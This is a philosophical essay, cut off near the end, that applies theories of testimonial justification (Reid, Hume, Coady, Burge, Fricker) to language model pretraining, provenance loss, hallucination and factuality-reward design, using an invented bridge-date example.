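# What the epistemology of testimony implies for training language models against hallucination

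## How a language model comes to repeat what people have written

The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that asks when and why it is reasonable to believe something because someone else said it. A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large collection of it. Almost everything such a model can state about the world comes from things people wrote, so when its claims deserve belief, it is largely because the people who wrote the text deserved to be believed. Developers who train models to get facts right therefore face the question of what counts as a good enough reason to repeat what somebody said, which philosophers have argued over since the eighteenth century.

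### Testimony, justification and defeaters

Philosophers use "testimony" for any statement, spoken or written, in or out of court, that someone offers as information and that someone else may come to believe as a result. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) gives the examples of believing a trusted friend, reading about world events in a newspaper, accepting a stranger's directions and receiving a diagnosis from a doctor. Robin Hill, a computer science lecturer writing in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of people who say they know their own birthdays because their parents told them.

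Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, and testimonial justification is whatever makes it reasonable to believe a claim because a source said it. A belief can be justified but false, as when you trust a careful friend who happens to be wrong, or true but unjustified, as when a wild guess turns out right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with two cases. In the first, a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and your belief is clearly justified. In the second, a stranger tells you the same thing, and it is much less clear whether your belief is justified, because you have no evidence for or against his reliability.

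A defeater is a reason to doubt a particular report. It may be a contradicting record, such as a map that shows the hotel across the river from where the stranger pointed, or evidence that the source is unreliable, such as the discovery that the stranger arrived in town this morning. A defeater can have defeaters of its own. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, and Tom's mother then insists that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library. Her statement would be a good reason to doubt the witness's belief, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Some philosophers also use the term for facts that the believer doesn't know but that would have undermined her belief if she had known them. In their sense of the term, a defeater can keep a belief from being knowledge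 even if the believer was reasonable to hold it.

Two views dominate the debate over what a hearer needs. According to one, reductionism, believing a report requires positive reasons to think it reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel would need some reason from her own experience to trust the answer, for example that people she asked in other towns mostly gave her correct directions.

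Anti-reductionism, also called non-reductionism, is the view that a hearer may believe a report unless there is a defeater. On this view, the traveller may set off for the hotel if she has no reason to think the stranger mistaken or dishonest.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady introduced the two labels in 1973, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the earliest clear statements of the positions to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume held that we trust reports because we have observed that they usually fit the facts. Reid held that trust is innate and strongest in childhood. Both sides accept that a hearer with an unanswered defeater is not justified in believing a report. They disagree about a hearer who has no reason either to trust the report or to doubt it, and someone reading a page by an unknown author on an unfamiliar website is very often in that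 position.

### From text to answers

Developers build a model in stages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, separates pretraining, which produces a general "base model", from post-training, which adapts that model to particular uses. Most companies publish little about the text they use, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the Allen Institute for AI's model of the same name down to the individual data sources.

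In pretraining, software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that training raises is

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

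summed over all the documents. The sum contains no term for whether a document is true and none for who wrote it. Suppose a collection held the same sentence about a bridge twelve times, in identical surroundings, with one opening year in three of the copies and a different year in the other nine. The best possible predictor would give the two years probabilities of 25% and 75%, whichever of them was correct.

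Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this way. Web pages made up 76.1% of the mix and academic documents 13.6%, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04%. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, using 100 billion tokens of more selectively chosen material. The developers had converted some of this material into questions and answers, including text from Reddit discussions (5.9% of the midtraining tokens) and Wikipedia (3.0%).

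Post-training usually has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of responses to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows that this sequence is still in use, describing pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens followed in order by midtraining, fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training mostly shapes how a model uses what it has already learned, since much of its factual knowledge comes from pretraining.

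A model can also get a claim while answering. In retrieval, a search system finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds their text to the model's input. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) note in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that a model is not guaranteed to rely on the pages it retrieved; it may state what it learned in training and cite a page anyway. Other systems write the answer first and then look for a supporting page, and researchers have found that citations made this way are often inaccurate.

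### Where the source drops out

Philosophers who ask whether a report deserves belief usually want to know who made it. A claim's provenance is the record of its source and of whom it passed through. Training data starts with a good deal of provenance. Most large training collections derive from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that stores each page's address alongside its text. Provenance is lost later, mostly as a side effect of sensible steps to clean and organize the data.

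The first of them happens when developers remove duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues deleted exact copies from their web collection, which cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They then looked for near-copies, such as articles that appear on several sites with different headers and footers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. If fifty sites carry one news agency story, a single copy survives, and it need not be the original. This is partly a gain, because fifty copies of one report do not amount to fifty independent reports. But it also discards the number of copies, which Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge was a weak signal of quality.

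The developers put some repetition back by scoring every web page for quality with a classifier and letting the highest-scoring pages appear up to seven times in the training mix. They trained the classifier with collections of instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples, and ordinary web text as bad ones. A page can resemble a helpful explanation and still be wrong about its subject, so the classifier measures something quite different from source reliability, the share of a source's claims of a given kind that are true. The developers also removed references to web addresses from the academic documents, which took out some of the information linking a paper to its own sources.

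The largest omission is each page's address, which standard pretraining leaves out when it feeds the model the page's text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observe that people adjust their understanding to the source, whereas language models "process all content as equivalent samples". Their example is Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, who appears online both in biographies and in a meme announcing that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Developers choose to leave the address out and could easily include it. When Gao and colleagues put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test scores of a conventionally trained one while using 33% less data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of added information and found that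 only the web address sped up pretraining; quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. Faster learning doesn't show that the model learns whom to believe, but it suggests that the address provides information missing from the text.

Only the text itself remains after the steps above, so an attributed claim, such as "the newspaper says the bridge opened in 1931," keeps its source. But newspapers seldom attribute their own reporting to themselves. The newspaper's own site is likely to make the bare claim, "The bridge opened in 1931," with the newspaper's name in the web address and page header, which are the parts most likely to be lost. Turning a page into questions and answers can also separate a claim from its source, since an answer may keep the claim without its context.

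*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophical paper, generalizes this into a prediction that training should preserve the broad patterns of how people report things more consistently than the identity of sources, their provenance or the defeaters that apply to them. On this account, a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It can write like a newspaper without being answerable for the report as a newspaper is. The prediction fits the pipeline, but the pipeline only shows what goes into training, and a model may recover something about sources from style, vocabulary and context. Khalifa and colleagues describe current models as "often oblivious" to where their knowledge came from. Retrieval preserves provenance better, because the search system can supply the page's title, address and date with its text.

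### Factuality grading and factuality training

People say that a model "hallucinates" when it confidently states something false or made up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods" and trace them partly to pretraining. A model can learn grammar well because its patterns recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern, and many appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays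 wrong, even when the text contains no errors.

Real training text contains errors, which gives a model a second way to be wrong. A false claim that the model repeats faithfully from a source is an inherited error, while a claim it produces without a source is a fabrication, even if it is true. In everyday use, people apply the word "hallucination" loosely to both and seldom say which they mean.

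Factuality grading measures how often a model gets things right. For a short question, the grader compares the answer with an answer key. For a longer response, it usually splits the text into separate claims and checks each one against documents or search results. The material the grader checks against is called the reference. The model may also abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, and graders differ in how they score abstention.

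Factuality training uses such checks to change the model. Most recent methods do it through reinforcement learning, with the grader's verdict as the reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out two typical designs. The first rewards the share of claims that the reference supports:

R = (number of supported claims) ÷ (number of claims in the response).

Since a model could get the maximum reward by writing one safe sentence, this design adds terms for the amount of supported detail and for relevance to the question. The second design checks the response against retrieved documents and is all or nothing. Suppose a response makes four claims about a bridge, and the documents support three but contradict the fourth, the opening year. The first design gives it 0.75 before the extra terms, and the second gives it zero. Both designs also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting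 version. Such rewards do not always work as intended. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that some in practice credited length, format or brevity. But even a reward that works as designed depends only on the response and the reference, not on how the model came by the claim.

### The bridge that opened in 1931

We can compare the theories by applying them to the same invented case, in which a bridge opened in 1931. A newspaper that is right about such dates 90% of the time gives the year as 1931, and a website that is right 60% of the time gives it as 1934. A user asks a language model when the bridge opened. The model might give any of the following five answers.

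| Answer | Year given | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1931 | The model learned it from the newspaper |
| B | 1934 | The model learned it from the website |
| C | 1929 | The model made it up |
| D | 1931 | The model guessed |
| E | 1931 | Not specified; the model cites a page that does not give this date |

The right-hand column is a stipulation. It would be hard to fill in for a real model, because the parameters contain no list of which document supplied which fact. The user does not see that column either. Answers A and D would give her the same four digits, and E would add a citation, which she might or might not open.

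## The view that reports may be believed unless there is reason to doubt them

Suppose a model's training data contains only one page about the bridge, by an author nobody has heard of, and nothing else in the data bears on the date. Anti-reductionists would say that a reader in this position may believe the page.

### The presumptive right

Anti-reductionists call this permission a presumptive right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if she has no undefeated defeater. She does not need to know the speaker's record, so a hearer who has just met the speaker can satisfy this condition as easily as one who has known him for years.

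The right to believe reports has limits. An earlier article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a computer's default setting, which saves a file to the current drive unless the user picks another. The article limits the rule to speakers who mean their words literally and seriously. Its central cases are easily known matters that people seldom have a motive to lie about, such as the time, driving directions, sports scores and historical facts. The year a bridge opened is clearly one of these. The rule does not cover opinions on controversial subjects or the assurances of used car salesmen, because experience has given hearers special reasons to object to them.

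Some anti-reductionists add a monitoring requirement. *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony* (Goldberg and Henderson, 2006) defends a version on which the hearer must also be sensitive to defeaters, meaning that she would have noticed any sign that the speaker was mistaken or lying. Suppose two travellers get the same correct directions from an honest stranger. The first would have hesitated if the stranger had pointed left while saying "right", and the second would have set off regardless. Only the first meets the requirement, although both hold the same true belief, neither has any reason to doubt it, and an observer who saw only this exchange could not tell them apart.

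### Why trust might have to come first

Thomas Reid's case for trust, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, rests on two dispositions that he thought God had planted in us to fit each other. The "principle of veracity" is a tendency to tell the truth. Reid thought it was present even in the greatest liars, who by his estimate speak truly a hundred times for every lie. He thought we tell the truth by inclination, as we eat food from appetite, but lie only for some further purpose, as we take medicine. The "principle of credulity" is a tendency to believe other people, which he thought was "unlimited in children, until they meet with instances of deceit and falsehood".

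Reid argued that credulity is innate because, he observed, small children are the most trusting and people become less so with experience. If we learned to trust people by observing that they were usually right, trust would grow with experience, and small children would be the most suspicious. He also argued that without a natural tendency to believe, most people could not find reasons to accept even a thousandth of what others tell them, and children could learn nothing from anyone.

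Alvin Plantinga gives a modern example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A five-year-old hears from his father that Australia is a large country that takes up a whole continent. The boy does not reason that his father has usually been right before. He could not have reasoned that way about the first things his parents told him, because he had no record of their being right. If he still learned something from them, then positive reasons cannot be necessary for learning from testimony.

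James Van Cleve, a reductionist, accepts that young children's trust is justified only pragmatically. Other critics question Reid's psychology, since experiments suggest that children trust more selectively than he supposed. These findings count against unlimited credulity, but not much against anti-reductionism with a monitoring requirement, because a child who is selective about whom to believe already has some of the sensitivity that Goldberg and Henderson describe.

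Like the five-year-old, a model at the start of pretraining has no other knowledge to check a document against, because its parameters are random. If it could learn only from verified text, it could not begin. But its developers are adults who choose the text and can find out a good deal about where it came from. By the end of pretraining, the model is no longer in the child's position either, because it has learned an enormous number of claims that a new report can agree or conflict with. Elizabeth Fricker, another critic of the presumptive right, once proposed a compromise for people under which adults need positive reasons to believe a report and developing children do not. Applied to models, her compromise would allow pretraining on text without positive reasons to believe it, but require a stricter standard afterwards.

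The argument also depends on the child later learning from deceit, as when somebody tells him an injection won't hurt and it does. A model in pretraining meets a falsehood only as more tokens to predict. *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, an Alignment Forum post that discusses GPT-3.5, conjectures that a model answering without a reasoning step usually repeats the answer it found in human texts that were given extra weight in training, such as Wikipedia, and does not weigh the evidence. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones often reason at length before they answer. If the conjecture is right, immediate answers come from something like Reid's credulity, except that the developers choose which texts to favor, whereas the child chooses whom to trust.

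### Whether intelligible reports must be mostly true

C. A. J. Coady argued that a language could not be understood if its reports were mostly false. A visitor learning an unfamiliar language by ear, for example, works out the word for rain because people use it when it is raining. If they used it mainly on dry days, she would translate it as something else, and if their remarks never fitted their surroundings, she would have no grounds for treating them as reports. Coady concluded that if we understand people's reports, most of those reports must be true.

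Not all anti-reductionists accept this. Brains kept in vats from birth and wired into a shared simulation could teach one another a language and report accurately on which simulated tree had fruit. But if they meant to describe a real world outside the simulation, all their reports would be false. This suggests that understanding connects words with whatever the speakers interact with, which need not be what they believe they are talking about.

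Coady's argument applies poorly to language models, because a model trained on text never matches the word "rain" with a wet street. If somebody added three years to every date in the training data, prediction would be about as easy as before, and the model would write fluently about bridges while getting every opening year wrong. The argument may still apply to the people who wrote the text, since they learned their words by matching them with things in the world. But its conclusion that testimony is mostly true covers everything people tell one another, including where the milk is, and very little of that reaches the training data. The conclusion therefore doesn't establish how accurate web pages about bridges are.

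Tyler Burge tried to derive the presumptive right from the nature of reason. According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept something that is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. In his words, "Intelligible affirmation is the face of reason; reason is a guide to truth." He meant that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and that rational beings have reliable ways of forming beliefs, so what they present as true is likely to be true.

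An obvious objection is that lying can be rational. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar serves his own interests at the expense of that function, and a hearer may presume that a speaker isn't doing this unless something suggests that he is. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, agrees with the Acceptance Principle but doubts this defence of it, because something can have a function and usually fail to fulfil it. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger, for example, may keep it alive even if most of the alarms are false. Reason might likewise present the truth only often enough to be useful. If Graham is right, the reliability of people's statements depends on facts about human social life that can't be worked out by reflecting on reason.

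Parts of Burge's account suit language models rather well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, a believer can have an entitlement in Burge's sense without understanding, or even having access to, what warrants the belief. A model that could not explain why it relied on a page could therefore still be entitled to believe it. The Acceptance Principle also applies to any rational source, whether human, Martian or, in Graham's phrase, "an intelligent blob".

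Burge's inference that an intelligible statement has a rational source is much weaker now than when he published it in 1993. When only people wrote sentences, a fluent statement of a date was decent evidence that somebody had a belief about the date, but a model can produce the same sentence without any source for the date. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were intelligible and presented as true, and all three were wrong.

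On Graham's reading of Burge, entitlement requires a way of forming beliefs that is reliable in "normal conditions", roughly those in which it developed, and the entitlement persists when the believer unknowingly leaves those conditions. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of normal conditions is the training data, so its entitlement would depend heavily on what the developers included. A model trained on largely accurate reports would keep its entitlement when it later read a lie it had no reason to suspect, while one trained on unreliable reports would lack entitlement even when reading an accurate page.

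### Fiction, advertising and machine-written text

The presumptive right covers only what a speaker presents as true. Novels are therefore not counterexamples, because a novelist who gives a detective a London address is not reporting where anybody lives. But it can be hard to recognise which sentences are presented as true. A person buying a novel can see from its cover and shelf that it is fiction. Without its title and web address, the first page of a realistic story may read exactly like a newspaper report, and a model that fails to distinguish them will treat fiction as testimony.

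Advertisers present their claims as true, but a self-serving claim is a standard example of one that a hearer has special reason to doubt. So the default of believing reports no longer applies once the reader knows she is looking at an advertisement. A mattress shop's advertisement is still a good source for the shop's opening hours, though a poor one for whether its mattresses cure back pain.

Anti-reductionists have more difficulty justifying default belief in machine-written text. The general idea of testimony does not exclude such text, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a testifier could be a reliable robot. A program that summarises a good reference work may be more accurate than most people. But Reid based the default on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, and Burge based it on the speaker being rational and having beliefs. Neither basis obviously applies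 to a page generated in bulk to attract search traffic. Anti-reductionists could restrict the default to human authors, which would require the model to recognise them, or extend it to machine-written text on the basis of measured accuracy. Extending it would be sensible, but trust would then rest on a track record instead of a presumption, as reductionists say it should.

### Training a model to accept by default

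For a model, "accepting" a report can mean giving the claim as its own answer, without attribution or a hedge. Whether the model also believes the claim makes no difference to how one would train it. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* summarises the theory that comes closest to a recipe in the philosophical literature. According to this theory, people follow the rule "Accept others' assertions" and learn factors that override it. People learn different factors, so they can react differently to the same report. A developer who followed this theory would keep the rule and train the model on the factors that override it.

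In pretraining, this view would mean keeping a page unless there was reason to doubt it, and also keeping the material that provides such reasons, which epistemologists call defeaters. A newspaper's correction is not much use if the model can't connect it with the story it corrects. Labels that mark a page as satirical, sponsored or withdrawn would be worth keeping, along with dates and web addresses.

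The contrast between the two travellers suggests how later training would teach the model to use defeaters. A developer could take a page that gives the bridge's opening year as 1934 and add an editor's note withdrawing the date to a second version. Training would reward the model for answering "1934" from the original page and for holding back when the note is present. A third version might add that the note was a hoax. The developer would need to compare the model's answers across versions to tell whether it had learned to use defeaters, because a model that always repeats the page gets the original right and one that always refuses gets the withdrawn version right.

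Anti-reductionism would also change how responses are graded. Suppose a response makes four claims. The reference supports two, contradicts one and does not mention the fourth. A reward equal to the share of supported claims would be 0.5, which treats the unmentioned claim like the contradicted one. If the fourth claim came from a page whose reliability is unknown and nothing counts against it, an anti-reductionist would not penalise it, and the score would be 0.75. Some definitions of hallucination are similarly permissive and accept any claim with support in the training data.

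This leniency does not extend to fabrications, because the presumptive right is a right to believe an actual report. In the bridge example, it does not cover Answer C (1929, made up) or Answer D (1931, guessed), even though D is correct. Answer A (1931, from the newspaper) is acceptable, and so is Answer B (1934, from the website) if the model had encountered only the website. If it had encountered both dates, each report would be a defeater for the other, and the model would need some further reason to prefer one, such as the newspaper's better record. Answer E cites a page that does not give the date, so the citation does not support the answer. A grader who sees only the response and a reference that does not address the claim cannot tell an unrefuted report from an invention, so the lenient rule is workable only where someone can trace the claim to a source.

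### The charge of gullibility

Fricker has called a default rule of this kind "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Her example is a reader who finds a post by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The reader knows nothing about the blogger and has no particular reason to doubt the post, so the rule allows her to believe it. Fricker thinks believing it would be plainly irresponsible. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that appears to report, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence that the aliens lie, but also none that they are sincere or that the marks mean in their language what they would mean in ours. Lackey concludes that the finder needs some positive reason to believe the report.

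Some anti-reductionists disagree about the cases and say that refusing to believe people without cause is also a vice. In Christopher Green's example, you suddenly find yourself in an unfamiliar place and seem to see objects through a window. You have no evidence that it is a window and not a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. Green asks why, if you may believe your eyes there, the finder of the notebook needs more evidence. One could answer that you shouldn't believe your eyes there either, at least about how big the objects are.

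In both examples, the reader also probably has some defeaters. Anyone who has spent time online knows something about anonymous blogs, and anyone who finds the notebook knows that tigers come from Earth. Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues that hearers cannot help using such background knowledge when they form beliefs from testimony, and that anti-reductionists must therefore modify their view or give it up. Adults, at least, may very rarely believe a report by default without using any other information. A trained model also has a lot of background knowledge, but having learned that tigers live on Earth does not ensure that it will use that fact when assessing a report.

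Another version of the charge is that the presumptive right is an unstable compromise. Laurence BonJour imagined a man with a reliable power of clairvoyance. Everyone agrees that the man should not trust his power if he has evidence that it is unreliable. BonJour thought he also should not trust it if he has no evidence either way, and a critic can say the same about trusting a speaker. Green replies that the law of fraud treats the two cases differently. A victim cannot recover money if she relied on a claim that she had reason to doubt, but she does not lose her case merely because she had no evidence that the seller was honest. This shows that the distinction between having reason to doubt and lacking evidence of honesty is workable. It does not prove that the victim's belief was reasonable, since courts also have to decide who should bear a loss, and they may prefer to protect people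 who trust others.

Goldberg and Henderson reply that anti-reductionists can also require hearers to monitor speakers. Fricker wants a hearer to assess every speaker, but she seems to mean that the hearer is alert enough that "if there were any signs of untrustworthiness, she would pick them up". If that is all Fricker requires, her disagreement with anti-reductionists seems to vanish, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. The remaining disagreement is over a hearer who has monitored properly and found no reason to trust or doubt the speaker. Anti-reductionists let her believe what she is told, while reductionists require a positive reason first.

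How much harm the permissive answer does depends on the surroundings. Let t be the share of reports that are true, d the share of false reports that the model rejects because it notices a defeater, and f the share of true reports that it rejects by mistake. The share of accepted reports that are true is then

t(1 − f) ÷ [t(1 − f) + (1 − t)(1 − d)].

With f set to zero for simplicity, if 99% of reports are true, then 99% of the reports accepted by a model that detects no falsehoods are true, and rejecting half of the false ones raises this only to 99.5%. For sources that are right 60% of the time, like the website in the bridge example, rejecting half of the false reports raises the figure from 60% to 75%. Directions from strangers are probably closer to the 99% case, which may be why gullibility seems such a small risk in the philosophers' favourite example. The open web also contains people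 who know how models use it. Someone who invents a fact about an obscure bridge can expect no other page to contradict it, and a model that accepts reports by default may repeat the invention to thousands of users.

### A model that notices no defeaters

A model might answer 1934 from the original page and still answer 1934 after an editor's note withdraws the date. Does that model have the presumptive right to accept the page's date when there is no note?

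Under the basic formulation, a hearer who "has" a defeater lacks the right to believe the report, but it is unclear whether this model has one. If the note's presence in the input is enough, the model loses the right when the note is there and keeps it otherwise. If the model must also register the note's significance, it never has a defeater and would be justified in accepting everything. On this second reading, a model that registered more defeaters would be justified less often. That can't be right, and it is a strong reason for adding the monitoring requirement.

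If justification also requires sensitivity to signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, the oblivious model lacks justification for every date it accepts. This includes the true dates it takes from honest pages with nothing against them, as well as the withdrawn date, because it would have accepted them whatever the signs. Burge's version is more forgiving, since his entitlement does not depend on this sensitivity. A model that developed among mostly true reports might then have the entitlement but be bad at noticing when it lapses. This offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, because the cases in which the entitlement lapses are the ones that produce inherited errors.

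A real model will probably notice some defeaters and miss others. It might catch a contradicting date but miss satire, or respect a retraction at the top of a page but overlook one in a separate document. This sensitivity varies in degree and by subject, and on Goldberg and Henderson's version, so does the right to believe. Developers would have to measure how a model treats doubtful sources separately for each kind of defeater, and let it accept reports by default only in subjects where it would have noticed the common kinds of defeater.

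## The view that trust in a source must be earned

Reductionists ask for more than alertness to defeaters. They say that a reader who finds a single page about the bridge, by an unknown author, should not believe the year it gives until she has some reason besides other people's word to trust it. This seems sensible for anyone reading the open web, but people can check very little of what others tell them, and a language model that has only read text has checked none of it.

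### Hume's account of witnesses

Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, not because we can tell by reasoning alone that they are reliable. He thought we would have no confidence in anybody's word if experience had not taught us that people have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying.

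Trust that comes from experience should also vary with it. Hume wrote, "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence." A hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other should leave him doubtful, while a hundred against one should make him fairly confident. He should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have a doubtful character, stand to gain, hesitate, or insist too violently. A reader can look for most of these signs in written documents too.

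How much testimony a report needs also depends on its content. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thought he "reasoned justly", because nothing in his experience resembled freezing, so he needed very strong testimony to accept it. A model is in a similar position when a user reports a surprising event from after its training text ends. If it proportions its belief to its evidence, it will doubt some true reports until better sources confirm them.

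Hume relied on more testimony than his account seems to allow. He rejected reports of resurrection because nobody had observed one "in any age or country", but he could not have checked this himself and had to learn it from what other people had written.

### People in general and one speaker in particular

Global reductionists think a hearer needs positive reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend says he got a puppy, and the hearer reasons that people mostly say true things, so he probably did. Local reductionists think the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this subject and occasion. For example, every time he announced a new pet in the past, she might have gone to his house and seen it.

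The global form has a problem even before anyone starts checking, because reliability varies by topic. Friends are usually right about what music they like and less often right about politics, so the average accuracy of everything people say tells us little about either. The average accuracy of the whole web would tell us just as little about a page on a bridge.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls testimony a "rag-bag category" for this reason and defends the local form. She is answering an argument for the presumptive right, which holds that we plainly gain knowledge from what people tell us but generally cannot confirm for ourselves that a speaker is trustworthy, so we must be entitled to trust speakers without confirmation. Fricker agrees that we gain knowledge this way and that trying to confirm the reliability of all testimony at once is hopeless. But she points out that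 a hearer needs to confirm only that one speaker is trustworthy about one statement, which is often possible.

Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if she makes it sincerely and is competent on the matter, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. A hearer may presume sincerity as long as she stays alert for signs of lying, but she may presume competence only on matters about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names, where they work and what they had for breakfast. On other matters, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. People are not nearly always right about the year a bridge opened, so a reader who knows nothing about the page's author should not believe the date. In conversations about everyday matters, Fricker's view is hard to tell apart from anti-reductionism with a monitoring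 requirement, but the two views often disagree about what to believe on the web.

A record of past accuracy can supply the knowledge a hearer needs, but Fricker thinks it is better to have an explanation of why the speaker said what she did. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from the farmer every morning because he has always brought it, until the morning he wrings its neck. The farmer's motives would have been a better guide than his record. Similarly, a newspaper with an excellent record may be a poor source on its owner's other businesses, and a reader who knows who owns it can see this before it makes a mistake.

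Fricker's standard is also less strict than the usual form of reductionism, which requires positive reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony. She allows hearers to judge a speaker using everything they already believe, including what they learned from other people, provided the evidence of the speaker's reliability does not come from that speaker. The difference hardly matters for most adults, who have some first-hand experience of nearly every kind of speaker, but it matters a great deal for a model trained only on text. On the strict standard, such a model has no positive reasons and is not justified in repeating anything. On Fricker's, it could use court records, encyclopedias and printed corrections to judge a newspaper, as long as it did not rely on the newspaper's own claims to be accurate.

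### Whether anyone can do enough checking

The standard objection to reductionism is that checking one witness usually means asking another. To find out whether Alice is reliable, I ask Bill whether what she said was true. Then I need to know whether Bill is reliable, so I ask Carly, and I either go on for ever or come back to Alice. C. A. J. Coady pressed this objection against the global form of reductionism. Fricker avoids part of the objection by letting the hearer stop at beliefs she already holds, though an anti-reductionist can reply that she acquired many of them through the same trust that Fricker no longer allows her.

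Another possible reply is that witnesses can support each other without anyone certifying each one separately. Suppose two people who have never been in contact are asked what year a bridge opened, and there are a hundred possible years. If both were guessing, they would agree only 1% of the time. So if they agree, the most likely explanation is that both know the answer, even if nobody has checked either of them before. I may still have to rely on testimony that the two were never in contact. But this replaces an endless series of questions about reliability with one about independence, which a reader can sometimes answer by comparing what the witnesses say.

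Coady also objected that nobody has the time or means to check more than a tiny share of reports about history, medicine or biology. Local reductionism requires fewer checks, but it requires them for each kind of source and subject, and a few checks are weak evidence. If somebody checks ten dates in a newspaper and finds nine correct, the newspaper's true accuracy on dates could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The website in the bridge example is about 60% accurate, so clearly telling the two apart would take several times as many checks, all of them on dates.

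Fricker expects hearers who know little about a speaker's track record to watch her for signs of dishonesty. Few people are expert liars, she writes, so their manner often gives them away. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) compares this claim with experimental evidence. Three reviews found that people correctly tell honest statements from lies 54% to 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Michaelian concludes that monitoring a speaker for dishonesty is no more reliable than trusting her blindly.

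Suppose 95% of statements are honest, and a hearer classifies both honest statements and lies correctly 57% of the time. About 96% of the statements she accepts will be honest, compared with 95% if she accepted everything, but she will reject 43% of the honest statements.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, accept that people are bad at spotting lies from behaviour, that training hardly helps, and that adults struggle even when the liars are three years old. But they argue that people protect themselves by considering whether a speaker is competent on the subject, whether she has a reason to mislead, and whether what she says fits their existing beliefs. One might trust Joan about Japanese prints, for example, but less so when she is selling one. They compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people don't fear collisions because everyone pays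 some attention to everyone else, usually without noticing.

The evidence from children fits this account. At 16 months, children notice when somebody uses a familiar word wrongly, and at two they often try to correct statements they think are false. By three they prefer informants who have been accurate before. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that three-year-olds also prefer the word of a benevolent person to that of a malevolent one. However, children only begin to understand that a liar's statement is false at about four.

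Some experiments seem to show that people believe first and evaluate later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave participants statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then told them whether each was true. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. But participants could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

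Sperber and colleagues also argue from evolution that people's trust must be calibrated well enough to benefit them on average, because they would not have kept communicating if listening had generally harmed them. This is plausible for people who live together and care about their reputations, since a speaker has less reason to lie if her listeners may catch her. It is much less plausible for a language model and the anonymous author of a web page, who loses nothing if the model detects a lie. The argument is also about how people behave, which may differ from how they should.

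The lie-detection experiments matter less for documents, because they mostly test whether people can read a voice or a face, and a web page has neither. A reader can still consider the source's competence, its motives and the content of what it says, which Sperber and colleagues emphasise. A language model could in principle assess all three from text, but it is unclear whether it has anything besides more text to check them against.

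### Checks that do not take anyone's word

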